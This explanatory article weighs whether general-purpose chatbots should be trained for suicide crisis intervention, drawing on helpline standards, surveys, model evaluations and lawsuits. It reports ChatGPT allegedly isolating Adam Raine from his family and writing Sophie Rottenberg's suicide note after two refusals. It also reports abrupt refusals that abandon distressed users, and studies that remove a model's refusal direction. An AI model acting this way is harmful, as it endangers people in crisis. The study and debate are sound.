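# Should General-Purpose Chatbots Be Trained to Perform Crisis Intervention?

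## What crisis intervention is and who does it

Crisis intervention is short-term help for a person in acute distress, aimed at getting them safely through the present danger and to further support. When the danger is suicide, the helper asks about it directly, works with the person to make the next hours safer, and connects them with whoever can help next. Emergency departments, telephone and text lines, and mobile teams do this work, and friends and relatives often do too. In the United States, the national line is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independently run centers. The nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health administers the network on a federal grant.

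Many people now take the same distress to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These are conversational products that companies have built on large language models for any task, and nobody designed or approved them as mental-health care. The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) has a taskforce on the subject. IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* names wider access to support as the possible benefit, and safety, accountability and equity as the concerns.

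Counseling and psychotherapy take longer than crisis intervention. A counselor helps a client with a problem, such as grief or a failing marriage, usually over several meetings. Psychotherapy treats a disorder or a lasting pattern by a defined method, often over months. One example is dialectical behavior therapy, which teaches patients to bear distress, regulate emotion, deal with other people and keep their attention on the present. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, counts it among the best-supported treatments for reducing suicide attempts. Crisis intervention happens in one conversation, perhaps two or three, and has gone well if the person is safe that night and knows where to turn the next day. The methods can overlap, since a helpline volunteer might suggest a breathing exercise, which is also a therapy technique.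 Much of the argument over chatbots is about whether a given reply goes beyond crisis intervention into counseling or therapy.

### From gatekeeper to clinician

A gatekeeper is a layperson trained to ask about suicide, encourage people to seek help and refer them to it, but not to treat them. Teachers, coaches and relatives can all be gatekeepers. One common course, QPR (Question, Persuade, Refer), teaches gatekeepers to ask whether a person is thinking of suicide, persuade them to accept help, and refer them to someone who can give it. *QPR Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention*, an entry in the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's program listing, puts the course at one to two hours. The benefits it lists include better knowledge about suicide and more confidence in stepping in, which are changes in the trainee rather than in the people the trainee later meets. Sweetser's *QPR Gatekeeper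 Training* describes the course as nonclinical and meant for general adult audiences. Gatekeepers need no license and have no supervisor. Even the instructors need only eight hours of formal instruction, according to NREPP's *QPR Gatekeeper Training for Suicide Prevention*, an entry in a registry of evidence-based programs.

The argument for training people so lightly is that they already see the person regularly. Augustana University's *QPR Mental Health Training* quotes the course manual's claim that family, friends and peers are often best placed to step in for this reason. A chatbot that someone uses every day also has regular contact with them, and one participant in the consultations behind the Partnership on AI primer asked whether chatbots might count as gatekeeper-equivalents. The comparison is only partial, because a friend can also sit with the person and drive them to a clinic.

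Crisis-line workers have more training and much more structure around them. Their usual title, "crisis counselor," misleads outsiders because many are volunteers. 988 Lifeline's *Careers, Internships, and Volunteer Opportunities* invites any "caring person" to apply for paid or unpaid work. The network relies on training and on checks on the center rather than on personal licenses. *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025) requires counselors to pass the required courses before they take a conversation alone. The center needs liability insurance and outside accreditation, though a new center may get a year's grace if its area needs a center.

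There is no single figure for training hours because each 988 Lifeline center writes its own curriculum around the network's clinical requirements. WellSpace Health's *988 Sacramento Suicide* describes volunteer training at one California center: a three-day orientation, in-person training at the call center, and, when a place opens, ASIST, a suicide first aid workshop that usually takes two days. Together, these take tens of hours. Practice varies enough between centers that Washington State set out to make training more consistent. Washington State Department of Health's *988 Crisis Counselor Model Training Development* describes the state's model program and its review of the curricula at its three 988 centers.

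The counselor's role in the conversation is fairly well specified. The *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2022) requires counselors to ask everyone who makes contact whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. Counselors may use their own words but should ask within roughly the first five minutes. If the person has had such thoughts, the counselor moves on to a safety assessment, which covers desire to die, intent, capability, and "buffers," the ties and reasons that help keep a person alive. The counselor then listens, fills in gaps, makes a plan with the person, and offers follow-up. The 2025 standards require the center to offer two further conversations to anyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours. The first should take place one to three days later.

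Counselors also work under supervision. A supervisor must be reachable whenever the center is open, and a colleague working alongside the counselor does not count as one. Whenever a counselor has requested emergency services, the counselor and supervisor review the decision, ideally within 72 hours. Centers also take part in monitoring conversations, and they review the transcript or recording after a complaint or serious incident. The standards regulate the service as a whole, and the trained volunteer is one part of it. Comparisons between a chatbot and a crisis counselor easily miss this supervision and review.

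Licensed clinicians (psychiatrists, psychologists, clinical social workers, professional counselors) diagnose and treat patients. They see the same patient over time, choose a treatment and adjust it. Their training takes years and includes a graduate degree, supervised practice (commonly around 3,000 hours for social workers and counselors in US states) and an examination. A state board grants the license and can revoke it. The license carries a scope of practice, which is the set of activities the profession's rules permit. Most licensed clinicians can work without a supervisor, but they take on a duty of care and, as Saltz and Leibowicz stress, enforceable legal boundaries on when and how to act.

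### Ideation, risk and the limits of prediction

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts with a plan and intent. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS, gives different providers a common language for how severe it is. The scale sets out five levels of ideation:

1. a wish to be dead;
2. thoughts of ending one's life, with nothing more specific;
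3. thoughts that include a possible method, without intent to act;
4. some intent to act, without a worked-out plan;
5. a specific plan, with intent to carry it out.

Separate questions cover behavior, such as preparations and earlier attempts. Past behavior is the strongest known predictor, and most chatbots have no record of it. Self-harm without a wish to die is distinct from suicidal behavior, but it often occurs in the same people and is associated with a higher risk of suicide later.

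Someone can move toward crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation, and their place on the ladder is a poor predictor of suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Prediction is difficult mostly because the known risk factors, such as isolation, depression or a recent loss, are common, while suicide is rare even among people who have several of them. False alarms therefore far outnumber correct predictions. Clinicians also rate some people low-risk who soon afterwards act on suicidal thoughts they never voiced.

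The 2022 policy for 988 crisis lines replaced the 2007 "Risk Assessment Standards" and uses the term "safety assessment" instead. Centers are not allowed to triage contacts by risk. Counselors must still judge whether someone is in immediate danger, but otherwise they focus on making the next day safer, whatever the person's level of risk.

The usual tool is a safety plan, which is a short written list of warning signs, coping steps, contacts and ways to make the surroundings safer. The person helps write the plan and has to supply most of its content, so the process of making it matters as well as the document. Saltz and Leibowicz, writing about chatbots, point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan.

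### Warm handoffs and active rescue

The helper eventually has to pass the person on to someone else. In a warm handoff, the helper connects the person directly to the next helper instead of only giving contact details. On the telephone, that means staying on the line until the two are talking. A person who gets only a number has to find the resolve to call it and then tell their story again from the start. Every 988 center must be able to make warm transfers and accept them from outside organizations. In Washington State, 911 operators can transfer behavioral health calls to 988 this way.

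Active rescue is the dispatch of emergency services to someone who has not agreed to it. The 988 policy allows it only when a suicide attempt is in progress or the risk is imminent, meaning staff believe the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future unless somebody acts. Counselors must first try to win the person's cooperation and look for a less invasive course. If that fails, they must request the dispatch with or without the person's consent.

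Active rescue is the most disputed part of crisis work. Route Fifty's *988-hotline counselors air concerns* (2024) reported that centers differ on whether to tell a caller that police are coming. Some let counselors say so and help the caller prepare, while others fear that the caller will hang up. Saltz and Leibowicz heard that active rescue can be especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines altogether because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold. That fear is probably part of why chatbots appeal to some people.

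Chatbot companies have so far not performed active rescue for people at risk of suicide. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing privacy, and Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that did by early 2026. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* does describe a small team that reviews conversations involving threats against other people. In discussing the self-harm policy, Axios cited the case of a 29-year-old woman whose mother had written about her in The New York Times. ChatGPT had not encouraged her to kill herself, but it had not alerted anyone, which Axios said a human therapist would have been required to do. State laws differ, however, on when therapists must break confidentiality and when they are only permitted to.

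### What shapes a chatbot's reply

When someone tells a chatbot that they want to die, the reply depends on the language model, the product and the policy, three layers that Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish.

The model layer covers what a chatbot learns in training. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) outlines the usual order, in which a model first learns patterns from data and then learns to turn them into helpful answers. ChatGPT refers Americans to 988 and people in Britain to Samaritans, which is part of the model layer because OpenAI built it into the model's behavior.

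The product layer consists of the features the company puts around the model, such as banners, buttons, break reminders and alerts to parents. Anthropic runs a classifier, a program that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm in conversations with Claude and triggers a banner with crisis resources. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that writes short notes on earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time, so a worrying remark on Monday can still inform the answer to an innocent-looking request on Wednesday.

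Policy means the company's rules and the people who apply them. It covers who may have an account, which conversations a human reviews, and whether anyone calls the police. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* shows how the layers address one problem together, with written principles for users under 18, model protections based on those principles, and safety notifications to parents.

Training chatbots in crisis intervention changes only the model layer. It can teach a model to ask about suicide plainly and to help someone write a safety plan. Connecting that person to a live counselor requires a product feature, and sending an ambulance would require a policy. The layers can also conflict, since good training helps little if a filter interrupts with a hard stop (a reply that ends or refuses the conversation and gives only a crisis number).

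### How many people, and the question they raise

The main public estimate of scale comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reported in October that around 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just announced 800 million weekly users, and ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) multiplied the two numbers to get 1.2 million people a week. By comparison, WellSpace Health's center, which serves Sacramento and more than thirty other California counties, answered about 94,000 calls, chats and texts in 2024, or about 1,800 a week.

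OpenAI's later updates on the subject gave no new percentage. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February. At the old rate, that would be 1.35 million people a week. In September 2026 the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users, which would be 1.8 million people a week at the same rate. The rate may have changed, however, because newer users may differ from earlier ones and people may now use the product differently.

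The 0.15% figure is uncertain. It leaves out people who express only a passive wish to be dead, and it covers only one company's product. False alarms, on the other hand, inflate it. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose a detector catches 90% of the users who are in danger and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, 150 of them in danger, it would correctly flag 135 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so about seven in eight flags would be mistaken. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a rare disease, gives no error rate for its own figure, and warns that its estimates may change materially. Even if the true number were a third of the original estimate, it would still be 400,000 people a week.

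There are three positions on whether developers should train general-purpose chatbots to perform crisis intervention. The first is that developers should give chatbots a crisis counselor's skills, because people in crisis already type to chatbots and many of them will never call a helpline. The second is that general-purpose chatbots should be kept out of therapy-like work altogether, because they lack the training, supervision and accountability that make such work safe when humans do it. The third is that developers should train chatbots for a limited role, close to the gatekeeper's, in which the chatbot recognizes the danger, steadies the person and hands over to people.

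## The case for training chatbots in crisis counseling

People already tell chatbots that they want to die, often at an hour when nobody else is available, or because they fear what would happen if they told a doctor or a helpline. Supporters of training argue that because the chatbot will respond in some way, even if only by refusing, its developer should teach it to respond well. Their argument doesn't require the chatbot to match a skilled human, only to be better than whatever help the person would otherwise get that night, and there may be none.

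The main appeal of training chatbots in crisis counseling is that they can reach people who don't get professional help. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) describes horror at the harmful replies revealed by lawsuits, but also hope, because many people tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts that they never take to a professional. Some credit the chatbot with keeping them alive. "It was better than any hotline," wrote one reader. *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot* adds that specialists are scarce and expensive to train, and that existing therapies depend on suicidal people seeking help, which many are reluctant to do. The shortage is worst outside rich countries. Nearly half the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 inhabitants, according to *Between Help and Harm*.

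### Why people in crisis choose a chatbot

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had used an AI system during a mental health crisis. They also interviewed 16 experts, six of them clinicians. About a third of the 53 had no professional or peer to turn to at the time, including some with a regular therapist. A third feared other people's judgment, and a quarter did not want to be a burden. One participant had quarreled with the boyfriend who was their only support.

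Most users vented to the chatbot or asked it for advice, and 79% were satisfied. Afterwards, 60% took a step that crisis workers would recognize as useful: 22% tried a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One user called the chatbot "a life-saving bridge" to the morning, when they could phone their therapist. Nobody called a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one, and one person found the repeated advice so frustrating that they gave up and went to sleep.

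These numbers are encouraging, but the sample favors chatbots. The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit. They included only people who had already used AI in a crisis, and could not include anyone who had died. They also defined a crisis broadly, and just four of the 53 participants described turning to the chatbot during active suicidal ideation.

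A later survey gets closer to suicide. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, questioned 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. Just over half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 10% had stayed in a psychiatric hospital. Participants could give several reasons for choosing AI over a person:

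| Reason | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Not wanting to burden or worry someone | 62.4% |
| Fear of judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Professional help unaffordable | 30.7% |
| Problem not serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
| Professional help not available soon enough | 29.2% |
| Fear of what might happen after telling a professional | 21.3% |

Cost and waiting times matter less here than proponents usually suggest, since 71% of these people were in therapy, on psychiatric medication, or both. The questionnaire listed more interpersonal reasons than practical ones, which probably skews the comparison. Still, some had specific reasons to fear disclosure. One participant worried that a hospital admission would leave nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease. Hiring more therapists would not help that participant much, and proponents can fairly say that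 a chatbot might be the only listener someone in that position will accept.

Three quarters of the participants found the conversations helpful often or very often, and 3% found them harmful that often. When asked what mattered in a reply, they rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations highest and emotional warmth lowest, though still high. Helping participants organize their thoughts was the chatbot behavior most consistently associated with good outcomes. It was also the behavior most closely associated with holding off from acting on suicidal or self-harm urges, among the 98 people who answered a question about this.

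Varadarajan and colleagues then asked all participants to rank six replies to a user who discloses suicidal thoughts and a partial wish to act on them. The most popular reply acknowledged the person and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants were split on connecting the user to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. The researchers also scored how strongly each person preferred resources and handoffs to continued conversation, where +3 is the strongest preference and 0 is none. People without suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged +1.30, while people with two or more markers of risk averaged +0.07. A referral alone therefore appeals least to the people it is mainly meant for. However, participants were judging replies to a hypothetical message, so their choices do not show which reply would keep someone safe.

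### The argument that refusal abandons the user

MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) calls showing a crisis number the "gold standard" for a safe response. John Torous, who directs the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, told Crisis Now that when someone tells a chatbot they are suicidal, it usually says, "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else." Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* warns that heavy-handed legislation could undo the good chatbots do as a kind of first aid, and that shutting down users' disclosures leaves them worse off.

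Ryan McBain, a policy researcher at RAND, and his colleagues made the best-known objection to the hard stop in a 2025 paper that Saltz and Leibowicz quote. They accept that a referral to 988 may help, but argue that ending the exchange there cuts it short artificially and could be seen as "a missed opportunity." The chatbot is available all night, but it stops the conversation just after the person has told it something very hard to say. In Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, McBain said that models should not "penalize individuals for sharing an emotional state." He would have the chatbot say that this sounds really difficult, urge the person to contact a mental health expert, and give the number.

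A refusal may also do harm. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) uses the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the harm that can occur when someone is confiding in a chatbot they have come to trust and a guardrail suddenly replaces its replies with a scripted message. Some users experienced this as rejection and described having to "fight with AI to get empathy." A referral also needs a follow-up. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) points out that only a minority of people shown a crisis line during an online search call it, so developers should expect users to decline the first referral. Current laws and evaluation frameworks do not specify what the chatbot should do then.

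Chatbots have become less likely to refuse outright when a user discloses suicidal thoughts. In an older set of tools covered by *The Goldilocks Zone*, 19% of responses to suicide-related queries said the user had violated the tool's policies, and only 11% included a follow-up question. In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues sent five consumer chatbots a message disclosing suicidal thoughts and asking for advice, 100 times each (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). Four gave a direct answer at least 90 times. Grok never did, but its underlying model answered every time when the researchers bypassed the consumer app, so the refusals came from the app. The case for training now has to rest less on ending refusals and more on improving what chatbots say when they answer.

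*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful experiment on that question, which tested eight models on about 3,200 social media posts from collections on suicide and self-harm. Each model received every post under four conditions: alone, with a label describing its content, with a response protocol that clinicians had helped write, and with both. Another language model then checked each reply for refusal to engage and for any of 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information.

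Labels alone made the models more willing to engage, but on the Reddit posts the share of faulty replies rose in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. The protocol, by contrast, reduced the share of faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons and also reduced refusals among the models that refused most. With the label and protocol together, 2–3% of replies to the Reddit posts contained a fault, compared with 18–64% for the same models without either.

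Goel and colleagues also investigated why the models refused. They recorded a model's internal activity on harmful requests unrelated to suicide and subtracted its average activity on harmless ones. The difference is a direction in the model's internal state associated with refusing. In the two models that refused most, this direction also predicted which suicidal posts they would refuse. Suicidal posts can apparently trigger the same internal process as dangerous requests. Removing the direction nearly eliminated explicit refusals, but the share of faulty replies rose in five of six tests. In one model, Phi-4-mini, it rose from 45% to 71% on the Reddit posts.

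So a model may get worse if it merely stops refusing, but it gets much better when given good instructions. This is about the most direct evidence currently available for the training argument. It is limited because most of the models were small, each test was a single reply, and the researchers put the protocol in the prompt instead of training the models on it. The protocol also covered only crisis intervention. It told the models to offer support, check immediate safety and connect people with help, and to avoid clinical assessment and treatment, so its success is little evidence of how they would perform in longer-term counseling.

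### What clinicians found in one open model

A chatbot can also withdraw gradually, without ever refusing. Judd, Vaz and colleagues, in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested for this in OLMo-2-32b, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data and code are public. From a meta-analysis of fifty years of research they took seven risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behavior:

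- an earlier psychiatric hospitalization;
- an earlier suicide attempt;
- earlier suicidal ideation;
- stressful life events;
- earlier self-harm without suicidal intent;
- hopelessness;
- a diagnosis of depression.

Clinicians wrote statements that each introduced one of these factors, and the team used them to create five fictional clients, each with the factors in a different random order. In July 2025, 43 volunteers played the clients. Forty were credentialed mental health professionals in the United States and three were trainees. In the past year, 88% had treated a client with suicidal thoughts or behavior. The volunteers put each statement into their own words, sent it to the model, and rated the reply before sending the next. The ratings covered five things clinicians would expect at a minimum: naming the risk, showing empathy, encouraging the person to seek support, giving a specific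 resource, and inviting them to keep talking.

The model nearly always showed empathy and urged the client, in general terms, to seek support. It gave a specific resource in 41% of its 829 replies. It invited the client to continue in only 14%, and did so less often as the conversation went on. For a client disclosing past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh. The model became more likely to name the risk as the conversation went on. On the first turn, it acknowledged past self-harm about 85% of the time but past suicidal ideation only 27% of the time.

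Clinical practice, by contrast, favors talking about suicide directly. Judd and colleagues cite research showing that asking about suicide does not give people the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts, and that interventions which address suicide directly work better than those which avoid it. They worry that someone who turned to a chatbot for fear of stigma will notice it withdrawing and take that as further stigma.

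The study tested only one model, which was comparable to GPT-4o mini and far behind those people use now, so its rates should not be applied to current products. It used five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven factors. The therapist who wrote each message was the only person to rate the reply, and the study did not measure effects on people at risk. Because each turn added exactly one risk factor, the study cannot distinguish a model's reaction to rising risk from a tendency to withdraw as conversations get longer. Failing to invite the user to continue is also milder than ending the conversation, because the user can keep typing. The study does show that a model can sound kind in every reply and still withdraw over the course of a conversation, which a test of single replies would miss.

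### The lay-counselor argument

Many crisis-line counselors are unlicensed volunteers, which complicates the common objection that crisis counseling belongs to professionals. If volunteers can do the work well without a license, then the lack of one is not in itself a reason to keep a chatbot from learning the same skills. Proponents can ask that a chatbot meet the standard for new volunteers rather than the one for clinicians.

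There is some evidence that models have the relevant knowledge. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) describes a test by McBain's team in which models rated the suitability of replies to a suicidal person. ChatGPT and Claude did about as well as counselors, nurses and psychiatrists had in other studies. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a review, reports that Gemini's score was near that of untrained school staff. Those models are now several generations old, and they rated replies as more appropriate than experts did. Recognizing a good reply is also easier than producing one in the middle of a long conversation.

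However, a volunteer's counseling is acceptable because it is supervised and reviewed, so the comparison with volunteers implies that a chatbot needs something like a crisis center around it, even if it doesn't need a license. A proponent might answer that an AI company could build much of this, with clinicians reading samples of conversations and one correction reaching every user at once. That is plausible, but one mistake would also reach every user, and a proponent who gives this answer concedes that training the model is only part of the job.

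### Where the argument is weakest

People also turn to alcohol in a crisis, so turning to chatbots does not show that chatbots help. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits as everyone else but more harm. Of all participants, 54% said that a chatbot had encouraged or normalized harmful behavior, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. At least one of these had happened to 67% of those with active suicidal thoughts and to 19 of the 21 participants who had been in a psychiatric hospital that year. Of the 107 people who said that staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very important to them, 65 said that AI helped with it often or almost every time. The gap between how much a goal mattered and how much AI helped was largest for this goal. All of these results rely on participants'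 memory rather than chat logs, and the survey does not establish whether chatbots made people worse or whether people in worse trouble had different conversations.

Proponents can reasonably reply that if chatbots sometimes normalize harmful behavior to suicidal users, leaving the chatbots as they are is not cautious. The argument from existing use only has to show that the developer already has these users and therefore owes them a competent answer. Companies have in effect conceded this much. OpenAI told NPR in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that it trains ChatGPT to recognize signs of risk, including indirect ones, to refuse requests for harmful information, and to point people toward someone they trust, a professional or a crisis line. The remaining disagreement is over how much further the training should go.

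The worry that better counseling will bring in more people is harder to answer. Suppose that training improves the replies to everyone who comes today, and that the chatbot's reputation then increases the number of people who come by half. This is a gain if the newcomers would otherwise have told nobody, but it may well be a loss if they would have told a sister or called 988. There are hints of both in the survey. About 16% of participants had no support except AI, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. But most participants, whether or not they were in treatment, said that AI had replaced some care. Varadarajan and colleagues cannot tell whether it displaced other help or filled a gap. They also raise a risk that develops more slowly. Experiments have found that people underestimate how willing others are to help, and someone who always takes their distress to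 a chatbot has fewer chances to find this out.

One reply is that making or keeping chatbots bad at crisis intervention to discourage people from using them would harm those who used them anyway. Another is that developers can train a model to encourage users to turn to other people. In the survey, participants whose chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted, whereas suggesting professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting anyone. This is a correlation from one survey, but it points to something a model could learn to do that a crisis banner does not.

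Even if both replies succeed, responding well is still far from doing the counseling. Only 34% of the survey's participants wanted AI to act like a therapist. Ajmani and colleagues treat the chatbot as a bridge to human help, and conclude that it should lower the immediate danger and make someone readier to reach another person. McBain, who objects to the hard stop, still told the Harvard Gazette that "we shouldn't feel comfortable" with chatbots engaging people who need an emergency response. He could imagine referring people to an expert suicide-prevention chatbot in five or ten years, if clinical trials had shown by then that it did better than humans.

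## The case against therapy-like behavior from general-purpose chatbots

Opponents of training usually still want a chatbot to respond to someone who is suicidal. The most defensible version of their position allows it to acknowledge what the person has said, give a crisis number and urge them to tell someone, but not to do the rest of a counselor's work, such as exploring the person's feelings over many messages, suggesting a treatment, or taking on the role of therapist. Opponents think a chatbot that does this work without the safeguards that apply to human counselors is more dangerous than one that plainly doesn't do it.

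Some organizations have publicly taken all or part of this position. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tells teenagers in its review *Claude* not to use Anthropic's chatbot for mental health advice or emotional support. Its testers posed as users aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic restricts Claude to adults. They concluded that Claude could not reliably choose between informing, listening and referring because it lacks the context that a friend, doctor or school counselor has. Testers who had shown signs of suicidal ideation in these roles could also open a new chat and get dangerous information that Claude had just refused to give them.

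Quebec's suicide prevention association runs a chat and text service staffed by trained counselors. Its advice page on suicide.ca, *Is ChatGPT Helpful When You’re Having Suicidal Thoughts?*, says ChatGPT can't replace a counselor. According to the page, such chatbots aren't trained to assess danger or help put safety measures in place, and they may give out wrong phone numbers or refer people to services that don't exist.

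Vaile Wright, who directs the American Psychological Association's work on health care innovation, is less categorical. She told NPR that chatbots clearly appeal to people who feel they are a burden to others and can help some people who are struggling. But she has seen their guardrails fail, and she wants regulation to ensure that errors are found before a product is released. Common Sense Media goes further on minors and thinks Claude should refuse to engage with a user who is evidently a teenager. If the teenager has just disclosed suicidal thoughts, that rule would lead to the hard stop that McBain objects to.

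### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint*, which the parents filed in October 2025, alleges that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late fall. According to the complaint, ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist," discussed suicide methods with him, offered to draft a suicide note and drew him away from his family. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, the chatbot allegedly replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see." When he wrote of leaving a sign of his plans where someone might find it and stop him, it allegedly asked him not to and added,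 "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

The amended complaint also concerns OpenAI's instructions for its models. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, reported for TIME that a July 2022 guideline had ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm. Before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI replaced this with guidance that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" and must not encourage or enable self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, calls the two instructions contradictory and says OpenAI deliberately relaxed its safeguards to keep people engaged. In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off a new list of disallowed content but kept the instruction not to encourage it. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred in April. That fits the family's theory, but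 a worsening crisis could also have increased his use.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that, in a court filing, the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. According to the filing, Adam told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it and, shortly before his death, that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for breaking its terms of use. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats, which needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep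 only some of them sealed.

The case is still open. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge had coordinated it with 12 others, over the objections of one plaintiffs' lawyer. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that there were 33 coordinated suits by December 1, 2026, and that the two sides still disputed whether ChatGPT is legally a product or a service. One of the newer suits concerns a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, well after OpenAI had announced stronger protections. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

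### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old whose case Axios cited in discussing OpenAI's policy on self-harm, had worked as a public health policy analyst. She died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. Her parents have not sued. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR the nearly 1,800-page log of Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT, and NPR published its account in August 2026.

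Rottenberg had moved in with her parents the previous fall as her mental health worsened. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. According to Reiley, the therapist, her parents and her best friend were all unaware of how serious things were. They learned of the conversations months after her death, when the friend looked through her laptop.

Most of the log consists of ordinary requests, such as for recipes, help with cover letters and names for a puppy. But Rottenberg had also given ChatGPT a popular Reddit prompt that told it to act as a therapist, and it introduced itself as "Harry, your personal therapist." She repeatedly asked it about psychiatric drugs, including doses and interactions, and Reiley was enraged that it answered as if it were a qualified professional. When Rottenberg said she was having suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage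 and gave her a six-step list that included seeing a professional, making a safety plan and contacting 988. It twice refused to write her suicide note, but when she asked a third time, it wrote the note that she left for her parents.

NPR showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a nonprofit for people with suicidal thoughts. She said ChatGPT had responded to what Rottenberg asked for and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking what they were like that day and what happened just before they started. She also noted that ChatGPT did not recognize Rottenberg's shame or explore why she didn't want to tell her therapist.

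Much of what Whiteside missed in the log is crisis intervention, which a developer could try to teach it. Opponents can read the log as a reason to stop chatbots from acting as therapists, and supporters as a reason to train them properly. But refusing a third time to write the note takes no counseling skill, and nobody on either side would defend writing it.

### What single cases can show about cause

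A complete log can establish what a chatbot wrote, and a single log can prove that a particular failure is possible. Rottenberg's log shows that a user could get past a refusal by asking again. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have let more slip to the people around her and "might be alive today." She may be right, but the log can't show what would have happened in that case.

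In Adam Raine's case, too, both sides' main factual claims could be correct. A chatbot can direct someone to help 100 times and, in other messages, discourage him from telling his family. A long history of suicidal thoughts also wouldn't rule out that the chatbot made things worse, since a bad reply is most likely to harm people with such a history.

The large number of chatbot users makes it even harder to tell whether chatbots cause suicides. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users died at that rate, more than 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. This estimate is rough because ChatGPT's users don't represent the world's population, but many people who die by suicide will have a chat history whether or not a chatbot contributed to their death. Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist who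 directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, wrote in MindSite News that people in outpatient therapy also die by suicide, and that the real question is whether chatbots make things better or worse.

The cases that become public are also a skewed sample. Families and lawyers search the chat logs of people who died, while people who survived a crisis have little reason to publish theirs. Individual cases are therefore good evidence of how a chatbot can fail, but they can't show how often it fails or whether it prevents more deaths than it contributes to.

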